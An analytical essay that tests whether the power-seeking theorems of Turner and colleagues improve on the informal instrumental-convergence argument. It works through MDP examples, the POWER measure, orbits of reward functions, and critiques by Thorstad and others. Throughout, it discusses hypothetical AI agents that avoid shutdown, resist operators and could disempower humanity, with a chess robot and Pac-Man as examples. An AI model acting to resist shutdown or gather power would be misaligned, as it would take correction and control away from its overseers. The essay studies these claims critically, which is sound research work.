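# Whether the power-seeking theorems have produced more than a formal version of an intuition

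## The informal claim and what would count as going beyond it

The power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about agents that pursue goals. Alex Turner, then at Oregon State University, proved them with several co-authors between 2019 and 2022. The best known paper, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), shows that in certain model environments, most of the goals an agent could have make it optimal to keep a range of options open, which often means avoiding shutdown.

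The theorems formalized an older claim called instrumental convergence, which holds that some means, such as survival and resources, serve a wide range of final goals, so agents with very different goals will pursue the same means. If that is right, an AI system with a harmless-looking goal could still have a reason to resist its operators. Some researchers had argued this informally for about a decade, while others thought it was just anthropomorphism, reading human urges into machines. Turner and his co-authors hoped to clarify that dispute, and it is fair to ask whether their mathematics added anything to the informal argument.

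### The claim in words

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave the argument its early form in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. In a conference talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he used his favourite example, a robot that cares only about chess. The robot can't play chess when it is off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Extra space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, including chess, so it has a reason to acquire them. It would play less chess if its goal changed, so it also has a reason to protect that goal.

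Omohundro thought that self-improvement would push AI systems towards reasoning this way, even if not all of them started out doing so. A system able to inspect its own workings would find and remove flaws such as circular preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, for example, will drive in circles and waste fuel. At the limit, the system would behave like the rational agent of economics, which maximizes expected utility by giving each outcome a number and picking the action with the highest average. So the argument needs a premise about rationality as well as one about the usefulness of resources.

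Eight years later, in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) acknowledged that the reasoning fails for "perverse" goals, such as the goal of turning yourself off, but set them aside as irrelevant to most real systems. By then he thought the argument was simple enough for his nine-year-old nephew to explain to friends. But "almost any goal" and "most real systems" are claims about quantity, and he had not counted goals or systems to support them.

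The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote the version that people usually cite, the instrumental convergence thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goals, for a wide range of goals and circumstances, and that this implies many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His candidates were self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. He disliked calling these "drives", because filing a tax return is also a convergent goal for people in modern societies and nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

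Bostrom also recognized that the value of more intelligence or resources depends on the agent's situation. An agent with reliable expert advisers may have little use for more intelligence of its own, and one that arrives after its competitors have taken everything may find nothing left to colonize. But he argued that even a goal as modest as making 32 paperclips could lead to unlimited acquisition if the agent gave up nothing to acquire resources, since it could always use more of them to check again that there really are 32.

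The word "implying" in Bostrom's sentence carries a good deal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits the thesis there. The first half, which he names Goal Realization, is a claim about usefulness: certain things would help with many goals. Goal Pursuit, the second half, is a claim about behaviour: many agents are likely to go after those things. Thorstad grants that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent has many goals at once, and the usefulness of a thing for one of them does not settle what the agent will do. (Arguments about human extinction need something stronger than either half, namely that agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree.)

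Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, notes that the concept of power plays little explicit role in Omohundro or Bostrom, and that later writers used it as an umbrella term for survival, resources, information and the rest. The single term is tidier than a list, but it makes the claim less informative. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom Tarsney quotes, calls power useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition". Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, which makes it close to a tautology that power helps achieve them. Any real content has to come from showing which actions lead to power, or how many goals favour those actions.

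### States, actions and rewards

To make such statements provable, Turner and colleagues used the Markov decision process (MDP), the usual model in reinforcement learning, where an AI system learns from rewards. A small invented example has all the parts of an MDP.

A robot starts in a hallway. It can switch itself off, and then it stays off for good. Or it can walk on to a landing, where one door leads to a library and another to a workshop, and whichever room it enters, it stays there. The hallway, the landing, the two rooms and the condition of being off are the five *states*. Switching off, walking on and taking one of the doors are *actions*. What happens next depends only on the present state and the action, never on how the robot got there. (In general an action may lead to several states with different probabilities. Here every outcome is certain.)

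A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state. The robot has a choice only in the hallway and on the landing, with two actions in each, so it has four policies. Two of them begin with switching off and differ only in what the robot would do on a landing it never reaches.

A *reward function* assigns a number to each state, and it stands in for the goal. Suppose the library pays 1 at every step and all other states pay 0. The *discount rate*, written γ, lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks later rewards: a reward that arrives after t steps counts only γᵗ times its size. The robot needs two steps to reach the library, and from then on it collects 1 at each step, so the total is

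γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ + … = γ² / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9, that comes to 8.1. Switching off or going to the workshop brings 0. The *optimal policy* is the one with the highest total, which here means walking on and taking the library door.

If the off state now gives a reward of 0.6 per step, the robot can reach it in one step for a total of 0.6γ / (1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 this is 5.4, which is less than the library's 8.1, so the robot should stay on. At γ = 0.5 the total is 0.6 for switching off and 0.5 for the library, so the robot should shut down. The goal is the same in both cases, and only γ, the weight on future rewards, has changed. The chess-robot story leaves out γ because it assumes that the robot cares about games it might play much later.

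In this example, three reward functions each assign a reward of 1 to one of the places where the robot can end up (off, library or workshop) and 0 everywhere else. Two of them make it optimal to walk on, and one makes it optimal to switch off. The last is Omohundro's perverse goal, which this count includes as one of the cases instead of dismissing as an oddity. Turner and colleagues do this kind of counting for far larger families of reward functions. Their measure, POWER, is roughly the highest total reward an agent can obtain from a given state onward, averaged over many reward functions.

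In this setting, the step between Thorstad's two halves, from usefulness to pursuit, is true by definition, because an agent that follows an optimal policy does whatever is best for its reward function. His bank robbery example still poses a problem, because the reward function now has to contain everything the agent cares about, including its scruples, and someone has to decide which reward functions to count. Reward functions are also limited in what they can express. As Tarsney notes, the reinforcement learning setting assumes that an agent maximizes a discounted sum of separate rewards, one for each moment. A goal about the whole course of events, such as keeping a promise made long ago, fits only if the modeller writes the relevant history into the states.

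### Carnap's standard and five tests

Rudolf Carnap used the term *explication* for replacing a vague concept with an exact one, and discussed it in the first chapter of *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). He said the new concept should be exact, and similar enough to the old one to take its place for the purposes at hand. It should also be fruitful, meaning that it lets us state many general laws or theorems, and as simple as the other three requirements allow. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, similarity keeps the new concept on the same subject as the old one, and the other three requirements are meant to ensure that it is an improvement.

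Carnap's own example was the concept of fish, which in everyday speech once included whales and many other animals that live in water. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept, cold-blooded vertebrates that live in water and have gills throughout life, because these animals have far more in common and so more can be said about all of them. People accept that the new concept excludes whales.

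An MDP is undoubtedly more exact than a story about a chess robot. Carnap also wanted a new concept to be more fruitful than the one it replaces, which is a separate question and a matter of degree. Fruitfulness can conflict with similarity to the old concept. A definition of power may yield many theorems because it has drifted away from what originally worried people. Carnap judged the fruitfulness of logical concepts by theorems, but that of concepts describing the world by empirical laws. Instrumental convergence is supposed to describe the world, so theorems about MDPs only partly show that the formal version is fruitful.

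Five tests follow from this, and a later use of the theorems can pass some and fail others.

1. *A consequence that the intuition did not suggest.* Someone who already accepted the chess-robot argument in 2008 should learn something from the mathematics, for instance a condition under which the tendency disappears. A result that such a person would have shrugged at does not pass.

2. *A correction of the intuition.* This is the whale. Where the exact concept and the old one disagree, one of them has to give way, and sometimes it should be the old one.

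3. *Further theorems.* This is Carnap's criterion in its plainest form, but it needs some care, because mathematicians can generalize nearly anything. A later theorem is worth more if it removes an assumption that made the first one irrelevant to real systems.

4. *A usable method.* Explication is supposed to pay off for some purpose, and the purpose here is to build AI systems that do not fight their operators. A quantity that engineers can compute, or a training procedure that someone derived from the theorems, would pass.

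5. *A prediction confirmed in trained systems.* This is the hardest. An AI system that resists shutdown bears out Omohundro quite as well as Turner, so the observation favours the theorems only if it depends on something they add, such as which change to the environment should make the resistance stronger.

The proviso in the fifth test also applies to the other four. Even a good result is little evidence that the theorems added anything if people could have reached it just as easily from the informal claim.

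### What rigour is worth by itself

A formal model can do badly on all five tests and still be worth having. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), which predates Turner's work, is a good example. It models a universe divided into regions. Each region has a state, and the agent acts in every region at each step. Some actions require resources and some produce them. The agent adds up how much it values the final state of each region and chooses the plan with the highest sum. Suppose it does not care at all about one region, such as the one where humans live, but can extract more resources there than the extraction uses, as solar panels can produce more energy than it took to make them. If those resources allow a better outcome elsewhere than the agent could reach without them, every optimal plan extracts resources from that region. The same holds if the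 agent cares about the region a little, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose there.

"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" adds a toy example, the Bit Universe, in which regions are strings of zeros and ones and the agent wants ones. The agent can burn a bit to gain a unit of energy, which ruins that bit forever, and can spend a unit to flip another bit. If it is indifferent to a region and there are enough zeros elsewhere, it burns every bit in that region or all but one. If it cares about the region, it turns what it can into ones and burns the rest, so it doesn't leave the region alone in either case.

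Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that their theorems are not mathematically difficult and will seem trivial to readers who already find Omohundro's argument obvious. By their own account, then, the paper more or less fails the first test. It does little better on the third, since according to Thorstad's survey most later power-seeking theorems build on Turner's model instead. The paper also contains no experiment and no method for engineers.

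Still, many people did not find the argument obvious. Omohundro recalls audience members who stood up, red in the face, to object to it, and he welcomed the new model as "a great start". The model helps people in such disputes find where they disagree. The physicist Frank Tipler had suggested that powerful machines would leave humanity alone because resources are so abundant elsewhere. In the model, that abundance does not protect a region if stripping it as well yields more resources than it uses, so an optimist has to argue about how much stripping it would use. Others had argued that intelligent machines would cooperate because trade is profitable. In the model, they do so as long as trading gains them more than taking.

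Formalizing the argument also helps its critics, because it makes the assumptions explicit. In this model, extra resources can never hurt the agent, which is a large part of what the argument was supposed to establish. The agent is also a perfect maximizer that stands outside the universe it acts on, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that this makes self-preservation, the chess robot's first concern, awkward to represent. Tarsney objects that results based on assumptions as specific as separate regions and particular rules for resource growth give only limited support to a claim about a wide range of situations. That objection would be hard to make against Omohundro's chess robot example, because he didn't have to specify the robot's world.

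## The theorem on optimal policies

Benson-Tilsen and Soares wrote resources and rules for spending them into their model, so its agents unsurprisingly seek resources. Turner and colleagues left resources out and used only states, actions and rewards, so any tendency an agent shows has to come from which states in the environment lead to which others. To study such tendencies, they needed a measure of how much power a state gives an agent and a way to count the reward functions that favour an action.

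### What an agent can bring about

Counting an agent's policies overstates how many options it has. The robot in the hallway has four policies but only three possible futures: off, library or workshop.

Turner and colleagues therefore count *visit distributions*. A visit distribution lists how often the agent will be in each state, with later visits discounted in the same way as later rewards. At γ = 0.9, the discounted counts for a robot that goes to the library are 1 for the hallway, 0.9 for the landing and 8.1 for the library. Multiplying each count by the reward of its state and adding the results gives the total reward of the policy.

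This separates what an agent can do from what it is rewarded for. The agent's options in a state are the visit distributions available from it, and the reward function only determines which of them is best. The agent has three options in the hallway and one in the off state.

Some options are never strictly better than all the others, whatever the reward function. If a door connected the library and the workshop, for example, the robot could walk back and forth between them forever, but staying in the better room would always give at least as much reward. Turner and colleagues call such an option *dominated*, and they ignore dominated options in several of their results.

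### POWER

Write V\*(s, γ) for the highest total that an agent with reward function R can get from a state s onward. POWER is the average of this number over many reward functions, with two adjustments:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it gets regardless of what it does next. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. An agent that collects a reward of 1 at every later step has a discounted total of γ/(1 − γ), and multiplying by the fraction gives 1.

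The paper gives a small worked example in which every state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The example compares three states.

One state is terminal, so the agent can never leave it. The agent collects the same reward at every step, and that reward is a single random draw with a mean of 1/2, so the state's POWER is 1/2.

In the state on the left of the diagram, the agent can stay put or step to a neighbouring state, but from there it has to come straight back. If the neighbour pays more, the best plan is to alternate. If it pays less, the agent stays. Either way, it collects the larger of the two rewards on the first, third and fifth steps and so on, and the left state's own reward on the steps in between. The larger of two draws averages 2/3. After discounting, the odd steps have a total weight of 1/(1 + γ) and the even steps γ/(1 + γ), so

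POWER(left) = (2/3 + γ/2) / (1 + γ).

This comes to about 0.61 at γ = 0.5 and falls towards 0.58 as γ approaches 1.

The state on the right also has one neighbour, but the agent can stay in either state. It gets the larger of the two rewards at every step, so the POWER is 2/3 for any γ.

Power-seeking is defined only as a comparison between two actions. One action "seeks" more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER.

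One early result goes a little beyond the informal argument, which lists useful things like money and energy but has no rule about reversible steps. If two states can each reach the other in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 when γ = 0.99. So a far-sighted agent gains or loses little power by a step it can immediately take back, and its power depends mostly on the steps it can't undo.

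POWER also departs from the ordinary idea of power because it assumes that the agent always finds the best policy. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say that you have the power to win the lottery. They describe an agent with an astronomical number of actions that must first go left or right. On the left, half of the actions lead to one final state and half to another. On the right there are three final states, but two of them can each be reached by only one action. POWER is higher on the right for most reward distributions, but an agent that learns by trial and error would almost never find those two actions, so the left is better for it.

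To fix this, they replace the optimal policy in the formula with the best policy the agent knows. With random rewards as before and γ close to 1, the starting state has a value of 1/2 for an agent that acts at random, 3/4 for one that can find three of the five final states, and 5/6 for one that can find all five. The main theorems use the original formula.

### Orbits and "most"

POWER depends on which reward functions go into the average. If all of them reward only being off, the off state has more POWER than any other. In the first draft of the paper, from 2019, Turner and colleagues avoided this by assuming that the rewards of all states come from the same distribution. They wrote that they could not prove much of interest otherwise, since someone could always tailor a distribution to favour any part of the environment. By 2021 they had found a way to drop the assumption.

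The *orbit* of a reward function is the set of all reward functions made by shuffling its rewards among the states. For example, if the robot gets 1 for being off and 0 in the other four states, the orbit has five members, each with the 1 in a different state. Walking on is optimal in the three members that put the 1 in the library, the workshop or the landing, and switching off is optimal in the original. The fifth puts the 1 in the hallway, which the robot leaves either way, so both actions are equally good.

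In the theorems, a statement holds for *most* reward functions if, in every orbit, it is true for at least half of the members that aren't ties. Each of those members counts equally, even if no designer would choose it, and critics later objected to that.

The same definition applies to beliefs about an agent's goal, expressed as a probability distribution over reward functions. Shuffling the states then turns one distribution into another. If the distribution treats all states alike, shuffling leaves it unchanged, so its orbit has only one member and the statement must be true of it. The new results therefore include the earlier ones, which assumed identically distributed rewards.

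At the other extreme, you may know exactly which reward function the agent has. Turner and colleagues correctly stress that their results cover this case too, but the claim is easy to misread. The theorems are about the shuffled variants of the function you know, and you would have to work out that function's optimal policy to find out whether it is in the majority.

### When one set of options contains a copy of another

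The theorems require a precise definition of when one action leaves more options open than another, and counting the options is not enough. One set of options *contains a copy* of another if swapping the labels of some states in pairs turns every option in the second set into an option in the first. The match must be exact, including how long the agent spends in each state.

The hallway fails this condition. The robot can switch off in one step but needs two to reach either room, passing through the landing, and no relabelling makes these paths match. This difference affects the result. There are 120 ways to assign the rewards 0, 8, 12, 14 and 15 to the five states. At γ = 0.5, switching off is optimal in 70 of them and walking on in only 50, even though walking on leads to two rooms, because heavy discounting often favours the closer state. As γ approaches 1, switching off is optimal in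 40 and walking on in 80.

Suppose shutdown takes an extra step because the off switch is in a cupboard. The robot has to enter the cupboard first, and from there it can only switch itself off. Swapping the cupboard with the landing and the off state with the library turns the future that ends in shutdown into the one that ends in the library. By walking on, the robot can therefore reach a copy of the only future available through the cupboard, as well as the future that ends in the workshop.

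In this house, walking on is optimal for most reward functions at any discount rate. To prove this, suppose a reward function makes shutdown the best choice. After the swap, going to the library is worth what shutting down was worth before, and shutting down is worth what the library was worth, which was less. The swapped reward function therefore favours walking on. Repeating the swap restores the original, so no two reward functions become the same one when swapped. Within an orbit, each reward function that favours shutdown therefore has its own partner that favours walking on, so the first group can't outnumber the second. Reward functions that give the workshop the highest reward can further increase the share that favours walking on.

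Proposition 6.9 is the general version. If the options after one action contain a copy of the options after another, the first action tends to seek more POWER and tends to be optimal, where "tends" means for most reward functions or distributions over them. This holds for every discount rate and in environments with chance events. Its side conditions mainly exclude cases where the agent could reach the same states by another route.

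In a 2021 interview on AXRP, an AI safety podcast hosted by Daniel Filan, Turner gave an everyday example. You need to go shopping, and you can first either ask a friend for a lift or tell him that you hate him and want him out of your life. If you insult him, you can still do everything you could have done otherwise except get a lift, so for most goals it is better to stay on good terms.

Turner called the condition "pretty delicate" in the same interview. If you changed one transition probability by 0.0001, the copy would no longer be exact and the theorem would not apply. He suspected that a slightly weaker conclusion would still hold, but he had not proved it.

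### Where far-sighted agents end up

The condition is much easier to meet for agents that care about the distant future as much as the present. Such an agent maximizes its average reward per step, which depends only on where it spends its time in the long run. Temporary stops, such as the landing that spoiled the match in the hallway, therefore make no difference.

For these agents, Turner and colleagues replace visit distributions with *recurrent state distributions*, which record the long-run share of time the agent spends in each state. A robot that settles in the library has all its long-run time there, and one that alternates forever between two rooms has half in each.

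Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of these long-run outcomes. Suppose the first set contains a copy of the second, and neither overlaps with the remaining outcomes. Then in every orbit, at least as many reward functions make it optimal to end up in the first set as in the second. The proof uses the same swap as before.

Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single state in which an agent could stay forever. If the agent can reach at least one other such state, most reward functions make it optimal to end up somewhere other than the first. The off state is a state of this kind, and it is also terminal, so an agent whose optimal policy ends elsewhere must never enter it. This formalizes the example of the chess robot that resists being switched off, without assuming that survival is a goal.

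The paper's more lifelike example is the video game Pac-Man. The agent plays by the game's usual rules, but an arbitrary reward function over states replaces the score. If a ghost catches Pac-Man, the game stays on a screen showing the final position. If he survives, he can still reach many other final screens, most of them on later levels, or circle through a level forever. Suppose a reward function gives the highest reward for dying to this particular ghost. Swapping that reward with the one for dying on level 53 produces a reward function under which the best policy is to survive 52 levels. Survival leaves many such swaps available, so average-optimal agents tend to keep playing.

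Filan asked what happens if the game shows the same "game over" screen however you die. Turner acknowledged that the result then disappears, and that far-sighted agents would not necessarily tend to prefer staying alive. Filan said he didn't expect this of smart agents, so average-optimal agents might be a poor model of them. Turner accepted that too, and suggested looking at agents with a discount rate close to 1 but below it, who still care a little about what happens on the way.

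This exchange can count for or against the theorems. They revealed a condition that the informal argument leaves out, namely that survival has to lead to a greater variety of lasting outcomes. But the condition depends on a detail of how someone lists the states, and the dispute over that choice later became one of the main objections to the theorems.

### Where power and popularity come apart

The claim that most goals favour gaining power can be false, although it sounds like a tautology if power is the ability to achieve many goals. An appendix to the paper contains a counterexample. The agent starts in a state with two ways out. If it goes north, it can still end up in any of three places. If it goes north-east, it can end up in only two of those three. With random rewards between 0 and 1 and γ close to 1, the northern state has a POWER of 3/4 and the other a POWER of 2/3. Yet going north-east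 is optimal with a probability of 2/3, because that is the probability that the agent can reach the best of the three places by that route, and going north would then be a detour.

Turner illustrated this on the AXRP podcast with a teleporter that can take you anywhere on Earth except one place. You could spend time upgrading it to reach that place too, which would give you slightly more power. But unless you wanted to go there, you would leave immediately.

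The two numbers differ because POWER measures how good a position is for an agent with an unknown goal, while the theorems about behaviour concern agents that know their goals. In the first draft, Turner and colleagues imagined an agent choosing where to start in the environment before it has a reward function. It should choose the state with the highest POWER, since it doesn't know yet what it will want. An agent that already has a goal can take the direct route to it.

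This corrects the intuition. The argument from Omohundro's chess robot obscures the point that extra energy would help with almost any goal but may not be worth the trip. The teleporter story needs no mathematics once somebody has thought of it, but it wasn't obvious to everyone who already believed in instrumental convergence. Turner recalls that when some of them learned that the claim fails in certain environments, they became suspicious of his model because they had thought the claim was simply true.

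In the detour example, both of the agent's routes lead to the same two places. When each option instead rules out the other's outcomes, the problem disappears for far-sighted agents. If one option's outcomes then contain a copy of the other's, the option with more outcomes tends both to have more POWER and to be optimal. The choice between shutting down and staying on is usually of this kind, because an agent that is off can't turn itself back on.

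A related limitation is that Theorem 6.13 and its corollary concern only where an agent ends up, not what it does before that. Suppose a robot can stand still at any spot in a large room. By the corollary, most reward functions make it optimal not to stay at one particular spot forever, but the robot may still cross that spot many times on its way elsewhere. Not staying in a state forever means never entering it only if the state is terminal, as shutdown is. We can therefore infer a lot about shutdown from the corollary, but much less about how an agent behaves while it is running. It doesn't follow, for instance, that the agent would first collect money.

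The word "most" can also mislead. Turner and colleagues note in a footnote that their comparisons, which always involve two alternatives, need not all hold at once. Suppose the hallway also has doors to a garage and a cellar, and the robot would have to stay for good in whichever it entered. It now has four choices, which lead to five places in all, because the landing still leads to two rooms. If the robot is far-sighted and the five places have different rewards, there are again 120 ways to arrange those rewards. The landing is the best choice in 48 of them, and each of the other three choices is best in 24. The landing is therefore optimal twice as often as any other choice, but in 72 of the 120 arrangements the optimal choice is something other than the landing.

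So an action can be optimal for more reward functions than each alternative without being optimal for most of them. For shutdown, this strengthens the informal claim, since the robot should switch itself off in only 24 cases and stay on in 96. But it weakens any claim that agents will tend to choose the most powerful option available, which a reader could easily take from the title *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

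### From the first draft to the published paper

The 2019 draft, *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, covered only deterministic environments, where every action has a certain outcome, and needed rewards to be identically distributed. Turner tried to drop that assumption in a blog post, *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems*, but later removed the proof sketches because the real theorems looked different from what he had expected. The version published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2021 allows chance events and uses the orbits to cover any distribution of reward functions.

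This generality meant losing the exact proportions that the first draft could give under its stronger assumptions. For example, if all the options worth considering end with the agent staying in one state forever, and it can reach 100 such states, a far-sighted agent has a 99% probability of ending up in a given group of 99. The draft also linked POWER directly to behaviour. With uniformly random rewards, if one next state contributes 100 times as much POWER as another, going through the first is at least 50 times as likely to be optimal.

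The published theorems generally guarantee only that there are at least as many reward functions on one side as on the other. You would expect a larger majority when there are many ways to fit a copy of the smaller set into the larger one, and Turner and colleagues raised this as an open question. Later work supplied stronger bounds, which Turner explains in his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

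By Carnap's standard this is still a good record. The orbit idea removed an assumption that hardly any real goal satisfies, and its proof is simpler to explain than the original calculations. It also traced the tendency to a symmetry of the environment, whereas the first draft had relied on an average over random goals. The informal claim includes no such symmetry, which would have been hard to find without the theorems.

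### What they proved and what they conjectured

Turner and colleagues proved their theorems for agents that always know the current state of a finite environment and behave optimally in it. Real tasks rarely meet either condition. A robot can't see behind a wall, and training usually produces a policy that falls short of the optimum. Turner and Tadepalli give these two gaps as their reason for extending the theory in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*.

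Within these limits, the results cover keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but not acquiring resources. In the 2019 draft, Turner and colleagues claimed that one of their theorems showed optimal far-sighted agents will usually acquire resources. In the published paper, they only conjecture that optimal agents with γ close to 1 tend to gather resources at the expense of any other agents around them. Nothing in the formalism represents a resource or a second agent, so a proof would need a richer model. Benson-Tilsen and Soares included resources in their model, and their simple theorems go further on that one part of Omohundro's list.

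The broader conclusions about AI changed as well. The draft ended by stating that far-sighted optimal policies of most reinforcement learning agents acting in the real world are "malign". In the published version, the authors caution that they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power. Turner was just as careful on AXRP, where he said that the paper alone should not significantly change anyone's view of real-world risk. In his dissertation he went further, predicting that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI a reason to take over the world. That prediction depends on assumptions about the real world that the theorems don't contain.

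Engineers can make little direct use of the results. Turner and colleagues conceded in the first draft that nobody could calculate POWER exactly for a realistically complex environment. They thought the results still offered a way to reason, which was to ask what an environment would have to look like for shutdown avoidance not to be common, and then check whether the real one looks like that. This is more disciplined than telling a story about a chess robot, but it still relies on someone's judgment of how to represent the real world as a diagram of states.

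It also relies on the goal being arbitrary. The authors concede in the published paper that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so designers know more about a system's goal than is assumed in a count of shuffled rewards. The authors reply that it may still be hard to find the members of an orbit that don't reward harmful power-seeking.

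## Objections to counting permuted reward functions

Critics of the theorems mostly question what a count of permuted reward functions measures, and why it should be evidence about the AI systems people actually build, rather than disputing the proofs.

David Thorstad has developed these doubts furthest. His *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) lists five objections: that the theorems prove something other than what the risk argument needs, treat the agent as both brilliant and simple-minded, ignore its designers, describe threats that might be easy to fix, and leave out morality. His June 2026 revision concentrates on three objections and incorporates some of the others into them.

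### From avoiding shutdown to taking over

According to Thorstad, an argument for catastrophe has to establish what he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue certain things so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. This is much stronger than the claim that many agents seek some power. Most people pursue money, but hardly anyone tries to rule the world, and Thorstad thinks most of us would find world domination unappealing even if we expected to succeed.

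The theorems support a different claim, that agents tend to avoid shutdown. Thorstad thinks this claim belongs to a later stage of the argument. It would explain why people can't just switch off an AI system that is already trying to disempower humanity, but not why the system would be trying in the first place.

Thorstad considers two ways to close the gap. The first is that an agent that wants to keep its options open might need to take resources and stop humans from interfering. But he cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's reply that disempowering humans can also close options, because it leaves fewer agents to interact with. An agent may also value its options, but not enough to cause a catastrophe. The second is that the theorems are about power. But POWER only measures how well placed an agent is to achieve its goals, and an agent could seek it to help people, drink green tea or save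 the whales. In the earlier version, Thorstad remarked that an agent that regards shutdown as the best outcome could even seek power by shutting itself down.

This objection is sound, but it applies to an inference from the theorem rather than to the theorem itself. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that agents would gather resources, and they write that they "do not yet formally understand" whether, when or why POWER-seeking tends to disempower other agents. Thorstad does understate the result in one respect, because he presents shutdown avoidance as a claim about agents whose goals would lead to catastrophe, while the theorem covers the shuffled variants of any goal. This matters because an AI system that resisted its operators in pursuit of a slightly mistaken goal would still be a problem for them.

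### Dreamland

Thorstad's second objection uses an invented environment in which a far-sighted robot can end up in any of three equally accessible states: off, in the library or in the workshop. If the three rewards differ, there are six ways to arrange them. Two of these give the highest reward to being off, so shutdown is best in 1/3 of the permutations.

We can replace the off state with Dreamland, a region of ten states. The robot can move freely between them and stay in any of them, but it can never leave the region. It only does something harmless there, such as counting sheep. The robot can now end up in twelve places, and the highest reward falls in Dreamland in 10/12 of the permutations. With a thousand dream states, the share would be 1000/1002.

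Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with an awkward choice. They could accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, but then we could easily remove the threat by teaching AI systems about Dreamland and letting them count sheep. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would recognize the trick and value all the sheep-counting states about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy for this answer, but if the number of states in Dreamland doesn't matter, it is hard to see why it should matter that shutdown is only one state.

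Suppose a robot gives the same reward to all ten dream states and two other, different rewards to the library and the workshop. Shuffling these rewards among the twelve places produces 132 different reward functions, and only two of them still treat the dream states alike. In the other 130, the robot values some dream states more than others. So the orbit of a fairly sensible goal consists almost entirely of strange ones, and the strange ones produce the large majority for Dreamland. If we instead treat Dreamland as one place and shuffle three rewards among it, the library and the workshop, Dreamland is best in 1/3 of the cases, as the off state was.

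The theorem gives the right count for Dreamland, so Dreamland is not a counterexample. It does show that the count depends on how someone divides the world into states, and that a longer list of states is informative only if goals distinguish between them. Dreamland would therefore also be a poor safety device, because an agent with an ordinary goal gains nothing from having many sheep to choose from.

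A defender of the inference could reply that the real alternatives to shutdown differ in ways that matter for many goals. An AI system that stays on could cure diseases, build ships or prove theorems. That is plausible, but it is a claim about which goals AI systems will have, and Omohundro had already made it informally. The theorem can't support the claim because it takes the list of states as given.

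### What the states record

Turner had already defended the theorems against related doubts on LessWrong, an online forum used by many AI safety researchers. One dispute concerned a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. Turner and his co-authors had suggested that optimal policies tend not to break the vase, since the robot has more options while it is intact. A critic objected that most reward functions either ignore the vase or favour breaking it. Moreover, swapping the rewards for "intact" and "broken" turns any reward function that favours an intact vase into one that favours a broken vase, so there are equally many of each.

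Turner answered that he had meant breaking the vase immediately. A robot that leaves it alone can always break it later. The published paper includes the word "immediately", which was missing from the version the critic quoted.

Suppose a far-sighted robot can end up in any of three places, with the vase intact or broken, and these six outcomes have different rewards. These rewards can be assigned to the outcomes in 720 ways. In half of them, an outcome with an intact vase has the highest reward, so the robot must not break it. In the other half, an outcome with a broken vase has the highest reward, but the robot loses nothing by waiting before it breaks the vase. Turner's claim is true because no assignment requires the robot to break the vase at once, and the definition of "most" leaves out ties. The critic is still right that in half of the assignments, the robot does best if the vase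 is eventually broken.

The reward functions that ignore the vase raise the same problem as the sheep. Under such a function, the reward for each of the three places doesn't depend on whether the vase is broken. If the places have three different rewards, the function has 90 shuffled variants, only 6 of which ignore the vase. A robot rewarded only for fetching coffee will knock the vase over if that saves it a step. The theorem still holds for the orbit of this robot's reward function, but the orbit is a poor guide to what the robot will do.

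The same critic also described a car on a one-way street with five points, at each of which it can wait or drive on to the next. The last point stands for shutdown. If rewards are random between 0 and 1 and the car is far-sighted, the first point has a POWER of 5/6, because all five points are still available from there. The second has 4/5, and the last has 1/2. But the point with the highest reward lies further on in 4/5 of the arrangements, so for most reward functions the car should leave the state with the most POWER. From the second point it should drive on in 3/4 of the cases, and from the third in 2/3. According to the abstract, optimal policies should be expected to seek power in certain environments, and the critic asked which condition this environment violated.

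Turner replied that waiting and driving on don't lead to separate sets of outcomes, since a car that waits can still drive on later. The prediction about shutdown also holds, because the last point is best in only 1/5 of the arrangements. He agreed that the paper should have explained the condition more clearly. The example therefore counts against a loose reading of the abstract, and it resembles the detour in the paper's appendix. The critic's broader complaint was that the paper gave no simple description of the environments it covers and no argument that they are the ones worth studying. Turner said that the theorems worked for nearly every environment he wanted to reason about, which didn't fully answer the complaint.

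The theorem itself also has a limit. Suppose one ghost in Pac-Man moves at random. Pac-Man can make the game end on one particular screen by letting a ghost catch him now, but if he survives, no strategy can guarantee that it will end on any particular later screen, because the screens show where the ghosts are. The futures in which he survives therefore contain no exact copy of the one in which he dies now, and the corollary about shutdown doesn't apply. Survival still seems to offer more options, but the paper's result doesn't establish this. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular chance events can make their condition hard to meet, and they leave sets of outcomes that are only "almost similar" to future work.

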